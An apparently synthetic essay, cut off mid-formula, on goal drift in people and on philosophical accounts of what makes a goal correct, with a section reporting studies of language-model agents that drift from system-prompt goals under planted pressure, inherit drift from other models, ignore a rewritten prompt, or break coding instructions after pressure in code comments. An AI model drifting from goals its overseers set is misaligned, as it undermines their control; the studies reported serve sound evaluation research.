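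So Ruth has to review her proxy regularly, using evidence that does not come from the proxy. Nguyen's own questions, such as whether one feels less "broken and awkward", meet this requirement. Ruth could ask whether she gets up the stairs more easily than last year, or whether her knee hurts. Her doctor and her friends can help, because they do not see her count. The friend on holiday with John and Shelley noticed how the step counters were affecting them.

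Days when the count and her health conflict are even more revealing. Ruth could write down in advance that she will stop walking if her knee swells, and then see whether she does. If she keeps finding reasons to make an exception, the count has probably replaced health as her goal. But one lapse proves little, because it might be ordinary weakness of will.

She could also leave the wristband in a drawer for two weeks. If she goes swimming, the count was probably serving her health. If she stops exercising, she may have come to care only about the number, but someone who used the count only to motivate herself to exercise would also stop.

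People sometimes notice that a measure has replaced their goal. Nguyen has heard from many who started wearing a step counter for their health or happiness and realised years later that they had forgotten about that larger goal. They couldn't see this in the meantime, and nobody knows how many people never notice.

Someone who adopted a ready-made measure before working out what she wanted, as many law school applicants may have, has no earlier goal to check it against. Nguyen, following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, suggests that she can still learn from how it feels to live by the measure. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, he first tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, as most beginners do, and his climbing days became full of dread. He then began to look for elegant climbs that he could do with control, and came home rested and happy. Misery usefully warned him that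 something was wrong, but not feeling miserable is little reassurance, because scores are enjoyable and, as Nguyen points out, a captured person can be energetic and wholehearted.

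## How goals drift over time

By sixty-seven, Ruth has put the wristband in a drawer. She has gradually stopped caring about her health, though no number has taken its place. This is goal drift, because she neither decided on the change nor would endorse it. Both conditions matter, since goals can also change for the better. Any such change is growth, whether or not the person chose it. The Ruth who gave up training to write a history of her town had a justified change of mind. Maturation usually involves no decision. A boy who wants above all to be famous at fifteen may find at thirty that he cares more about his friends, and be glad of it.

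The size of a change in someone's goals does not show whether it is for the better. John Newton, the English clergyman who wrote "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the early 1750s, even after a religious conversion. Over the following decades he came to abhor the trade, and in 1788 he published a pamphlet against it. This was a large change, and hardly anyone would call it a loss. A surgeon who used to put her patients slightly ahead of her income and now puts her income slightly ahead has changed much less, but some of her patients may now have operations they don't need.

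What matters is whether the person would endorse the change, and her answer may depend on the age at which someone asks her.

### Which self has the authority?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks her to agree. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, but in middle age he asks her to let him revoke the document.

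Parfit thought the wife might reasonably feel that the middle-aged man cannot release her from a promise she made to the young one. But this concerns whom she owes the promise to, and the young man could still have been wrong about the land. Neither self has authority just because he came first or last. Suppose a young reactionary had made his wife promise to keep the land from the peasants, and had grown more generous by forty-five. The young reactionary would have just as strong a claim to speak for the man's true self, yet most people would call the later change an improvement. If we call the socialist's change a loss, it is probably because we think the peasants should have the land.

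Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes. Bovens (2021), in *Coping*, distinguishes two versions. In one, the fox stops liking grapes. In the other, he likes them as much as ever but tells himself that these are unripe. The second fox has a convenient belief, much like Ruth's belief that running is dangerous, and only the first fox's wants have changed. Elster called such a change *adaptive preference formation*, in which people's wants shrink to fit what is available without their noticing. He contrasted it with deliberately training oneself to want less, as the Stoics did.

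Suppose Ruth loves walking in the hills at fifty, but her knee gets worse and by sixty she no longer wants to go. She is content, but that is weak evidence that she has lost nothing, because the bad knee may have produced her contentment. If an operation restored both her knee and her wish to walk, she had probably only adapted to what her knee allowed. Her earlier wish is the better guide to her goals, since she had it when she was free to go or stay. But it is not decisive, because at fifty she did not know what life without hill walking would be like, and people who become disabled often find new things to value that they would keep even if they recovered.

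L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) describes changes that the earlier self cannot judge. Paul's main example is having a first child. A woman who has never had a child cannot fully know what it will be like for her, and the experience may change what she cares about. She might rate a life of broken sleep and missed promotions poorly before the birth but be unwilling to give it up afterwards. Paul suggests that she can still choose rationally by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become. Critics rightly reply that she can learn a lot from other parents, but those parents have already been through the change. If she cares less about her career afterwards, neither her earlier nor her later self can settle alone whether that is a loss. The best judge would be someone who still felt drawn to both lives, as some parents do not.

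### Tests for telling drift from growth

One possible test for drift is whether the earlier self would approve of the change. It gives the right answer for Ruth, but it would count Newton's change as drift, because as captain of a slave ship he would presumably have been appalled to learn that he would turn against the trade. Under this test, a person can hardly learn that her goals were wrong, because she has to judge the lesson by those same goals.

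Asking whether the later self approves has the opposite fault. Someone who has joined a cult after months of isolation may fully approve of her new goals. The fox who no longer likes grapes would also pass this test, as would the middle-aged landowner if he is comfortable enough.

A more promising test is whether the person would approve of the process that changed her once she learned how it worked. The fox would probably feel foolish on learning that he stopped wanting grapes because he couldn't reach them. But the cult member might learn how the leaders cut her off from her family and deprived her of sleep, and reply that she needed all of it to see the truth, because the process shaped the values she uses to judge it. The test can also rule out a good change. A man who volunteers at a hospice to impress a colleague may come to care about the patients, and though he would be embarrassed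 by how his concern for them began, there is nothing wrong with it.

The philosopher John Christman, who has defended a test of this kind, adds that the person's reflection must not itself result from distorting influences. That deals with the cult, but we then have to decide which influences distort. Loneliness, grief and a good teacher can all change people without their consent. Asking what the person would want if she were fully informed and rational raises the wider question of what makes a goal correct.

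The tests are more useful as evidence than as definitions. Ruth's case is fairly clear because all the tests agree. Neither her earlier nor her later self approves of the change, and she would be sorry to learn how much of it came from her friends moving away.

### Do people see it coming?

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argue that most people, unlike the young Russian, do not expect that they might change. In their study of values, 2,717 adults rated the importance of ten values, such as security and success. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers compared, for example, the predictions of thirty-year-olds with the recollections of forty-year-olds, since both cover the same decade of life. People predicted less change than those ten years older remembered. The gap shrank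 with age but remained among people over fifty.

Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study did not follow anyone over time, so the older group might have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had checked this for personality, using a separate survey that tested the same Americans about a decade apart. Agreement between the two tests was 0.52, where 1 would mean no change. Agreement was 0.51 between people's current and remembered personalities, but 0.65 between their current and predicted ones. This suggests that people underestimated future change rather than exaggerated past change, although the survey used a different questionnaire, and the researchers did not check this for values.

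The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg found a subtler problem, which the blog post *Reflecting on the end of history illusion illusion* (2013) explains with an example much like this one. Suppose Ruth rates adventure at 5 out of 10 and thinks that in ten years she is equally likely to rate it 3 or 7. Her best single prediction is 5, so the researchers would record that she expects no change, although she expects her rating to move by 2 points. This objection does not fully explain the finding, because Quoidbach and colleagues also asked 1,163 people how much they had changed or would change "as a person". That question covers change in any direction, and people still expected less change than others remembered.

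In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) questioned 155 American students twice, a year apart, and another 203 twice, about four months apart, around graduation. Across measures of personality, values and quiz performance, the students changed more than they had predicted (d = 0.72) and more than they later remembered (d = 0.51). Part of this measured change must be noise, because people answer the same questions slightly differently from week to week. Ellenberg's objection applies to these predictions too.

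It does not apply to another of their findings, that students expected more improvement than occurred (d = 0.22). In the first study, students whose personality scores fell over the year dropped by an average of 12 points out of 100, but they had predicted a rise of nearly 4. This group includes people whose scores fell partly by chance, so the true gap is probably smaller. Still, the students seem to have expected growth and thought little about decline, which may be why drift surprises people.

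An average can also make an error look more common than it is. In *Life satisfaction and the ‘end of history illusion’*, Busseri and Harris (2020) analysed 2,390 Americans' predictions of how satisfied they would be with their lives nine years later. On average, their satisfaction changed by 0.97 points on an eleven-point scale, more than the 0.82 they had predicted. But only 36% had expected too little change, while 38% were right and 26% had expected too much. These proportions could be different for goals, because the study measured how satisfied people were, not what they wanted.

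### How stable values are

Few studies have followed adults' values for long. Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 Dutch people seven times over twelve years. For each value, they calculated how well people's ranking relative to one another at the start predicted their ranking at the end. The average correlation was 0.44 over the full twelve years and about 0.53 between one survey and the next, usually one to three years later. If the correlation between consecutive surveys were below 1 only because of measurement noise, perfectly stable values would also give about 0.53 over twelve years, and the underlying stability would be roughly 0.44 / 0.53 = 0.83. This estimate is somewhat high, since some values do change within a year or two. Still, most people's values seem to change slowly. The youngest generation's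 values were the least stable, with a correlation of 0.34.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used data from a representative German panel that ran for 26 years and a group of German peace activists whose values were tracked for 18. Values kept changing until about the age of forty. As people aged, they put more weight on helping others and less on success and power, which is some comfort to anyone who shares the young Russian's fears. They also came to care more about order and tradition. These averages could hide many people who became more selfish. They also can't show whether the changes were drift or growth, because neither panel asked people whether they endorsed the changes.

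Members of Giving What We Can pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, usually until they retire. The organisation's evaluation of 2020 to 2022 found that members became less likely to record donations as time passed, but that those who still did gave more, so average giving held up. Nobody knows how many of the others had stopped giving and how many had only stopped recording it. In 2018, Joey Savoie, a charity founder, made an informal count of a few dozen acquaintances who had been committed to effective altruism five years earlier. His impression was that roughly half had dropped away.

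Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge promise to give away at least half their wealth, during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank critical of the pledge, reported in 2025 that of the 22 American signatories who had died, 8 had kept the promise.

All these figures measure behaviour, so, like Ruth's gym attendance, they cannot distinguish drift from weakness of will or bad luck. They also leave out people who stopped caring about the goal years ago but still pay towards it because they forgot to cancel the bank transfer.

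### Agents with a written goal

Researchers can measure drift more directly in language-model agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks step by step. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had agents manage a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions given at the start, set a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The agents then received news articles and emails that favoured profit, including emails from employees unhappy with the fund's direction. None of these messages directly told an agent to change its goal.

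Each agent also did a comparison run without the pressure. The drift score was the difference between the two runs:

drift = share of budget spent on the right stocks without pressure − share with pressure

If an agent spent 80% of its budget on low-emission stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, its score was 0.2. The researchers counted negative scores as 0.

They tested four models from 2024. When the prompt simply stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

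Another experiment tested whether a means could turn into an end, much as a proxy can replace a goal. The agents had to pursue profit for up to 64 rounds of trading and then return to cutting emissions. Three of the four drifted substantially, and more so after longer profit phases. The exception, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest version it often failed to sell the ones it already held. When the researchers asked the agents at the end what goal they were following, those that had drifted most in their trades were the most likely to name a different goal.

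The researchers concluded, partly from evidence they consider only suggestive, that the agents mostly continued the pattern of their earlier actions. Replacing the profit phase with meaningless text of the same length produced much less drift, so the length of the transcript was not the main cause. When the researchers cleared the transcript but left the portfolio as it was, drift no longer increased with the length of the profit phase.

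In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from 2025, which hardly drifted under the same pressure. But many drifted when they took over partway from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. Only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably across versions of the experiment. Several others named the correct goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept the wrong stocks they had inherited. In a person, that would look more like weakness of will than drift.

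Keeping the original goal was sometimes a mistake. In one test, Menon and colleagues rewrote the system prompt halfway through, and some models kept pursuing the old goal. This counted as a failure because whoever wrote the prompt had the authority to set the goal, so scoring the models did not require judging whether they had grown wiser.

Agents also drift more easily in some directions than others. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested three models on programming tasks, using comments in the code to pressure them to break their instructions. The models readily abandoned instructions that conflicted with security or privacy, but tended to keep instructions that protected either. Violations generally became more common as a task went on. An agent that breaks an instruction to protect a user's data has drifted from its written instructions, but the user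 might be grateful.

### What people lack

To measure Ruth's drift in the same way, researchers would need a record of her goal at fifty, a comparison with how she would have changed if her friends had never moved away, and agreement on who may revise the goal.

Her memory is a poor substitute for the record. At sixty-seven she may say that she was never very keen on exercise, and if she is like the students whom Molouki and colleagues followed, she will underestimate how much she has changed. Long-running surveys do keep people's old answers, but we can learn little about why she wanted to be fit from a rating of how much she valued security or success. For the second Ruth, researchers could compare people whose exercise partners moved away with similar people whose partners stayed. That would show how much losing a partner matters on average, but not whether Ruth would have kept going.

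She could make the record herself by writing down at fifty what she wants and why, though the wording would matter. Menon and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when it was told explicitly that the goal covered stocks the fund already held, so some apparent drift came from unclear instructions. "Stay healthy" is much vaguer, and leaves open whether Ruth may accept a frailer old age in order to write her book.

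The letter would be more useful if she also wrote down what she would accept as a good reason to stop. Suppose she wrote that she would give up exercise only for illness or for something she cared about more. If she reads this at sixty, after she has stopped, and finds that neither applies, she has good evidence of drift. She might still decide that her younger self worried too much about her health, and the letter could not prove her wrong.

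## What makes a goal correct

Ruth's letter could not settle whether she was right to give up exercise, because what she once wanted does not show what she ought to want. This report has so far treated health in later life as her correct goal, but once she stops caring about it, accounts of what makes a goal correct differ on whether it still is.

There are three main answers to what makes a goal correct for a person:

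- On the **endorsement account**, it is the goal she endorses now.
- On the **ideal-adviser account**, it is the goal she would want for herself if she were well informed and reasoned well.
- On the **objective account**, some goals are right for her whatever she thinks or would think.

| Did this person miss their correct goal? | Endorsement | Ideal adviser | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth, at fifty, watches television instead of exercising | Yes | Yes | Yes, if health is worth having |
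| Ruth, at sixty-seven, no longer cares about her health | No | Probably, since she would be sorry to learn why she stopped caring | Yes, if health is worth having |
| John Newton, as a young man, makes a profitable voyage with a slave ship | No | Only if a fully informed Newton would have rejected the trade | Yes |

The definition of goal drift already goes beyond present endorsement, because it asks what Ruth would endorse if she looked back over the change.

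### What she endorses now

Endorsing a goal is more than wanting something. On Tuesday evening Ruth wants to stay on the sofa but endorses going to the gym. The endorsement account therefore allows for weakness of will. Under this account, nobody else has the authority to overrule her, and an interviewer can find out what she endorses by asking her.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans. A chatbot interviewed them about how an AI should answer difficult requests, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. One value that emerged was helping her find people with more life experience. Participants then judged which of two values was wiser in that situation. The values of women who had themselves sought advice about abortion often ranked highest, so people's present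 judgements can include a willingness to learn from those who know more. Afterwards, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well, which is a good reason to think it was fair, but people can be satisfied with a process that reaches the wrong answer.

The main objection is that people endorse things that turn out badly for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. One could reply that her real goal is a happy marriage and she is only wrong about the means. This reply works for her, but not for someone who has never tasted pineapple and would love it. He doesn't want pineapple, so he isn't choosing the wrong means of getting it, yet he seems to be missing something good.

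### What she would want if she knew more

The natural way to correct a mistaken goal is to ask what the person would want if she knew the facts. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick considered this idea in 1874, and four later thinkers developed it in different ways.

The American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive *cognitive psychotherapy*, in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind, without rewards or pressure. Brandt thought that some aversions would fade because they come from untypical examples. Ruth's fear of running comes from one neighbour's death, and she might stop being afraid if she kept picturing all the runners who did not die.

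The economist John Harsanyi distinguished people's *manifest preferences*, which they show in their behaviour, from their *true preferences*. In 1982 he defined true preferences as those a person would have if he knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the best state of mind for making a rational choice. Harsanyi wanted society to satisfy true preferences, except those that come from sadism, envy or malice. This exception shows that he did not expect information alone to remove such motives.

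Peter Railton added an important refinement in 1986. A fully informed person needs different things from an uninformed one. *Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. Her fully informed self already knows and has no wish to look it up. Railton therefore asked what the informed self would want the actual self to want:

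X is good for Ruth if a fully informed and rational Ruth would want the actual Ruth, in her actual situation, to want X.

In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids, even though he doesn't crave them now.

The Australian philosopher Michael Smith used the same structure in the 1990s to explain what people have reason to do. Suppose a man has just lost at squash and is so angry that he might hit his opponent if he tried to shake hands. His perfectly rational self would not be angry and would shake hands, but would advise him to leave the court. Smith also claimed that fully rational people would all end up wanting the same things for anyone in a given situation. If so, the ideal-adviser account would give the same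 answers for everyone in that situation, much as the objective account does.

There is a strong case for the ideal-adviser account. It explains how people can be wrong about their own good without giving someone else's tastes authority over them, because the adviser starts from their own desires. It also fits how people deliberate. Someone unsure about a job offer asks what she would think if she knew the company better, or if she weren't so flattered by the offer.

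### Would her advisers agree?

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, calls this approach "unworkable". To advise Ruth, her ideal self has to compare the lives open to her. Sobel argues that some lives can be judged only by living them, and that living one can spoil a person's ability to experience another. Someone who has lived in ten cities, for example, can no longer know what it is like to be a contented villager who has never wondered about leaving.

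The adviser could perhaps live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and remember them all at the end. But suddenly recalling a life is different from living it, and the process might drive her mad. Her outlook would also change over time. At one point she might advise Ruth to keep exercising, and at another to write the history of her town and accept a frailer old age. She would be fully informed and rational both times, and the account gives no way to decide which advice Ruth should follow.

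Some replies lower the demands on the adviser. According to *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of this debate on LessWrong, the philosopher Mark Murphy suggested that requiring the adviser to know less might avoid Sobel's objections. Anton Tupa argued that an adviser could judge a life accurately without adopting the outlook of the person living it. Addiction gives Tupa's view some support. A version of Ruth who had lived as a heroin addict would know how strongly addicts want heroin, but that would give her no reason to recommend it.

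A commenter on the same outline argues that advisers may disagree without this being a problem. An account of a person's good need not rank every pair of lives, just as a definition of baldness need not classify every head. If informed versions of Ruth disagree about exercise and the book, perhaps neither life is better for her. This seems right for close cases, but if advisers disagreed about most of the important choices, we could seldom use the account to show that anyone had gone wrong.

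*Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV* proposes a parliament in which many informed versions of a person vote and bargain. The result depends on the voting rule. Suppose three informed Ruths rate the exercising life 1 unit better than the writing life, and two rate the writing life 4 units better. Exercising wins a majority vote by 3 to 2, but writing wins by 8 to 3 if the parliament adds up the units. The facts about Ruth's desires do not determine which rule is right, so the parliament's designer has to choose one.

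### Would the adviser still be Ruth?

Connie Rosati objects that the adviser may no longer be the same person as the one being advised. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's article, describes a woman who freely points out her friends' faults and lacks the empathy to notice that it hurts them. Her adviser must have that empathy to understand the situation fully, and will probably want her to be kinder. But the woman may not care what such a different person wants for her. Similarly, a man who hates chocolate has no reason to order it because an imaginary version of himself loves it.

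Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of obtuseness means choosing which sensibilities to develop, and a person must already be of a certain sort to appreciate either life fully. Someone who could appreciate both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that Rosati's arguments show the idea to be difficult but not impossible, and that they apply only to advisers who know everything. A person could still recognise an adviser who knew only what she herself could know. Beaulieu (1997) replies instead that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the tactless woman admires kind people and would like to be one, she already has a reason to listen to an empathetic adviser.

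These replies work well for moderate changes. Ruth would recognise herself in a version of herself who had read the statistics on heart attacks, and would probably take her advice. But as the adviser learns and changes more, she shares fewer of Ruth's mistakes, and Ruth has less reason to accept that the adviser speaks for her.

The philosopher David Enoch asked in 2005 why the adviser should be ideal. *Against utilitarianism* quotes his comparison with a watch. We have reason to keep a watch in good order because it tracks the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, any reading would be right, and we would have no such reason to change the battery. Similarly, if Ruth's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why they need correcting first. A defender of the ideal adviser can answer that a desire concerns an object, and that someone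 who has never tasted pineapple has no settled attitude to pineapple as it really is. Information gives his desires the right object, so the defender need not assume that they track some independent value. This answer justifies correcting his ignorance, but it is less clear that it justifies making him calmer or more consistent.

### Better off by their own judgement

Economists face the same problem when they advise governments, because people's choices don't reliably show what is good for them. Many now try to work out what people would have chosen if they had made no mistakes. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*.

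The best-known version comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's book *Nudge* (2008), which recommends arranging choices to make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines what that phrase means. Thaler and Sunstein call decisions bad if people would not have made them with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Someone who met those conditions would closely resemble the idealized person in Harsanyi's and Railton's accounts.

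Thaler and Sunstein's standard example is a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Suppose a customer, Joe, takes cream cake when it is at the front and fruit when fruit is there. The director has to put something at the front and wants to know which one Joe really prefers.

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel developed a more cautious method. They separate the options, here cake and fruit, from *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that affect the choice but that the planner considers irrelevant to its merits, such as position on the counter. The method then has two steps:

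1. Discard choices made under conditions that impaired the person's ability to attend to information, process it or carry out a decision.
2. Say that one option is better for the person only if the remaining choices favour it whatever the ancillary conditions.

Suppose Joe once took the cake because he mistook the fruit for a wax decoration. The planner discards that choice. On other days Joe saw both desserts clearly and took whichever was in front. These remaining choices conflict, so the method does not rank cake against fruit. If he always chose either of them over cold porridge, the method ranks both above porridge. Bernheim and Rangel accept that planners may have to work with incomplete rankings.

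Present bias shows how much depends on the first step, deciding which choices to discard. On Monday Ruth wanted to go to the gym the next day, but on Tuesday she preferred to stay at home. If a planner treats the temptation to stay at home as an impairment and discards Tuesday's choice, Monday's preference becomes the standard. But one could also discard Monday's choice, on the grounds that Ruth could not then feel how tired she would be. Infante and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in an experiment where workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Workers were more likely to choose unhealthy snacks when choosing in the late afternoon, when they were presumably hungrier. Hunger explains the difference well, but it does not show whether the healthy or the unhealthy choice was the mistake.

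### A rational agent inside a faulty shell

Infante and colleagues argue that purification rests on a hidden picture of the mind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Purification aims to satisfy the preferences a person would have if her reasoning were free of error.
2. These preferences have to be her own judgements. If they were simply facts about, say, nutrition, the planner could promote health directly and would not need to mention preferences.
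3. To guide the planner, they must rank the options and must not change with the display.
4. So each person must have some way of reasoning that would produce complete and stable preferences if nothing interfered with it.
5. Nobody has shown that people have any such way of reasoning.

Purification assumes, without evidence, that each person has a perfectly rational agent inside them, and it treats ordinary human psychology as a faulty shell that keeps this agent from getting what it wants.

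Defenders might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 2, and the shell with the fast, automatic thinking he calls System 1. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later and mostly helps when automatic thinking has difficulty. They see no obvious reason to expect it to produce a complete set of consistent preferences by itself.

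They test the idea by imagining SuperReasoner, who has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer, the self-control of Gandhi and all published information, but is otherwise exactly like Joe. He knows how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. No known rule of reasoning determines how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth, so he may find that neither dessert is better overall. He still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front, and since he has to eat something, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by following it. Removing all of Joe's errors may therefore leave his choice just as dependent on the display.

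If a rational person must have a fixed preference, SuperReasoner could adopt one, arbitrarily if necessary, but the director would learn nothing from it about what Joe already prefers.

The statistician Leonard Savage once faced such a choice. He had set out the standard axioms for rational choice under risk, and found that his own preferences between imaginary gambles broke them. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. But he also preferred a 10% chance of $2,500,000 to an 11% chance of $500,000. Under the axioms, both choices depend on the same comparison, so he could not keep both preferences. After redescribing the gambles as lottery tickets, he reversed the second preference and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues point out that reversing the first would have made him equally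 consistent.

In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2023) defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, roughly the quality of a person's reasoning, from structural rationality, roughly how well her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that structural rationality can explain the idea behind purification without assuming an inner agent. This answers the charge of bad psychology well, but it does not obviously help the cafeteria director, because always preferring cake and always preferring fruit are both coherent.

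Purification works best when the person already has a goal that determines which option is better. Infante and colleagues accept that households make a mistake when they overpay for the same electricity, because nobody disputes that paying less is better. If Joe had told the director that he wanted help losing weight, she would have a good reason to put the fruit at the front. But she would be relying on a goal that Joe endorses, and if he had no such goal, removing his errors would not give him one.

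### What humanity would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies the idea of informed preferences to all of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wanted to know what a machine far more intelligent than people should do for them. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him what he asked for would not help him. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for what Fred would choose if he knew better.

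*Coherent extrapolated volition*, or CEV, is roughly what people would want if four things were true:

- **They knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
- **They thought faster.** Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes would see an easier way after another week's thought.
- **They were more the people they wish they were.** Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says it is to protect others, but really he hates Steve. He also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified by his plan if he hated less. His volition does not include the murder.
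- **They had grown up further together.** People's views develop through contact with others, so the machine should not predict what each would conclude alone in a padded cell.

The machine would then act where these wishes agree. Yudkowsky wanted the strength and clarity of a wish to count as well as the number of people who share it, so a weak and confused preference among 60% of people might count for less than a strong and clear one among 10%. He also wanted it to be easier for people's extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. The machine should be more cautious when it cannot predict what someone would want, when the person's wishes contradict themselves, or when they are so far from her present views that she could not understand them. This last safeguard addresses a worry like Rosati's.

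The main difficulty is that informed people may not agree. Sobel's problem arises even among versions of one person, and CEV has to deal with billions of people who start from different religions, loyalties and ideas of a good life. Smith's claim that rational people converge would solve this, but nobody has shown it to be true. Yudkowsky answers that if the wishes are too chaotic, the machine should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. That is prudent, but it gives people no guidance on the questions that divide them.

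The result also depends on how the machine extrapolates. Someone has to decide how much faster people are imagined to think, which of their wishes about themselves count, and whether to include only humans. Yudkowsky wanted people's extrapolated wishes to settle these questions too, but the machine needs an initial procedure to find those wishes, and a different procedure might lead to different ones.

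*Ideal advisor theories and personal CEV* defends the proposal by pointing out that Brandt and Railton were defining what is good for a person, whereas CEV is a method of finding out. Unlike a definition, which must get every case right, a method can be useful even if it makes some mistakes. But if CEV is like Enoch's watch, it must measure something, and one still needs an account of what that is.

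### Goals that are right whatever anyone thinks

Some philosophers conclude that a goal can be correct independently of what anyone wants or would want. John Rawls imagined a talented man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks. Rawls accepted that if the man knows all the facts, reasons well and still wants to count grass, then counting grass is good for him. Defenders of an objective account think the man is missing something, because friendship, knowledge and achievement are worth having even for people who don't want them.

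This account most directly explains why Newton was wrong to trade slaves, whatever a fully informed Newton would have wanted. It is less convincing about a person's own good. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* expresses the common intuition that we should not judge someone's life by goals completely alien to her own. For example, it would be odd to congratulate the grass-counter for giving up his hobby for a career that did not interest him.

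There is also the question of how anyone could know which goals are right. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that human evolution may have led people's values away from the truth. They compare people to someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that he was given a pill designed to make him believe it. The belief might still be true by coincidence, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it. The argument about values has the same form:

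1. Natural selection strongly shaped human values.
2. Natural selection favours what helps organisms reproduce, whether or not it is right.
3. So people are not justified in trusting those values.

For example, ancestors who favoured their own group may have left more descendants, even if strangers mattered just as much.

Some versions of the argument cast doubt only on particular values, such as selfishness, the wish for revenge or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. These versions are more plausible because they leave other values that people can use to correct the suspect ones. The most ambitious version casts doubt on all values. It would also undermine the plan to build an AI that follows whatever moral theory is true, because the judgement that an AI should do so is itself a value.

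Dale and Saad call these arguments extremely controversial. Some critics object that the arguments would undermine too many other beliefs as well. It may also be more reasonable to reject an argument than to abandon nearly everything one values because of it. Evolution could also have favoured some correct values by coincidence. For example, it could have led us to think pain is bad because ignoring pain is dangerous, and pain may in fact be bad. But this reply requires trusting some of our values already, such as the view that pain is bad.

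In 2006 the philosopher Sharon Street argued instead that the evolutionary challenge is a reason to prefer an account that starts from what people value, such as the ideal-adviser account. If what is right depends on people's own attitudes, there is no independent truth for evolution to have led them away from, just as nobody worries that history has led us away from the true rules of etiquette.

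People's present values can still be mistaken. Dale and Saad describe someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If what is right is what she would accept with full information, and she would drop the belief on learning how it evolved, then the belief is mistaken by her own standard. Ruth's wish to stay healthy probably has evolutionary origins too, since ancestors who did not mind falling ill would have left fewer children. But if Ruth learned this at fifty, she would most likely still want to be healthy enough to climb the stairs at seventy.

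## Whether a person's goals can be recovered from flawed behaviour

On most accounts of what makes a goal correct, what Ruth herself wants matters, so an AI system meant to help her would have to find that out. It could ask her, but if it ran her calendar and phone, it would have a much longer record of what she does, including every evening on the sofa and every run she avoided because of her neighbour's death.

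### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, programmers give a system a *reward function*, which puts a number on each outcome or action, and the system learns by trial and error to act in ways that score highly. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, researchers start with a record of behaviour and look for a reward function that would explain it. Steinhardt and Evans (2017), in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an expert parking a car. The algorithm receives a record of the car's positions and the driver's steering and braking, along with a simulator of how cars move, and infers what the driver was trying to do.

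Copying the driver would be simpler, but a copy could not park better than the driver did, and might fail in a street the driver had never seen. Someone who knows the goal can look for better ways of reaching it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who set out the method in 2000, also thought a reward function often describes behaviour more briefly than a list of actions does.

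Even expert drivers make mistakes, so the algorithm needs a model of error. According to *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), the usual methods assume that people act optimally apart from some noise in their decisions. The standard formula is:

probability of an action ∝ exp(β × reward)

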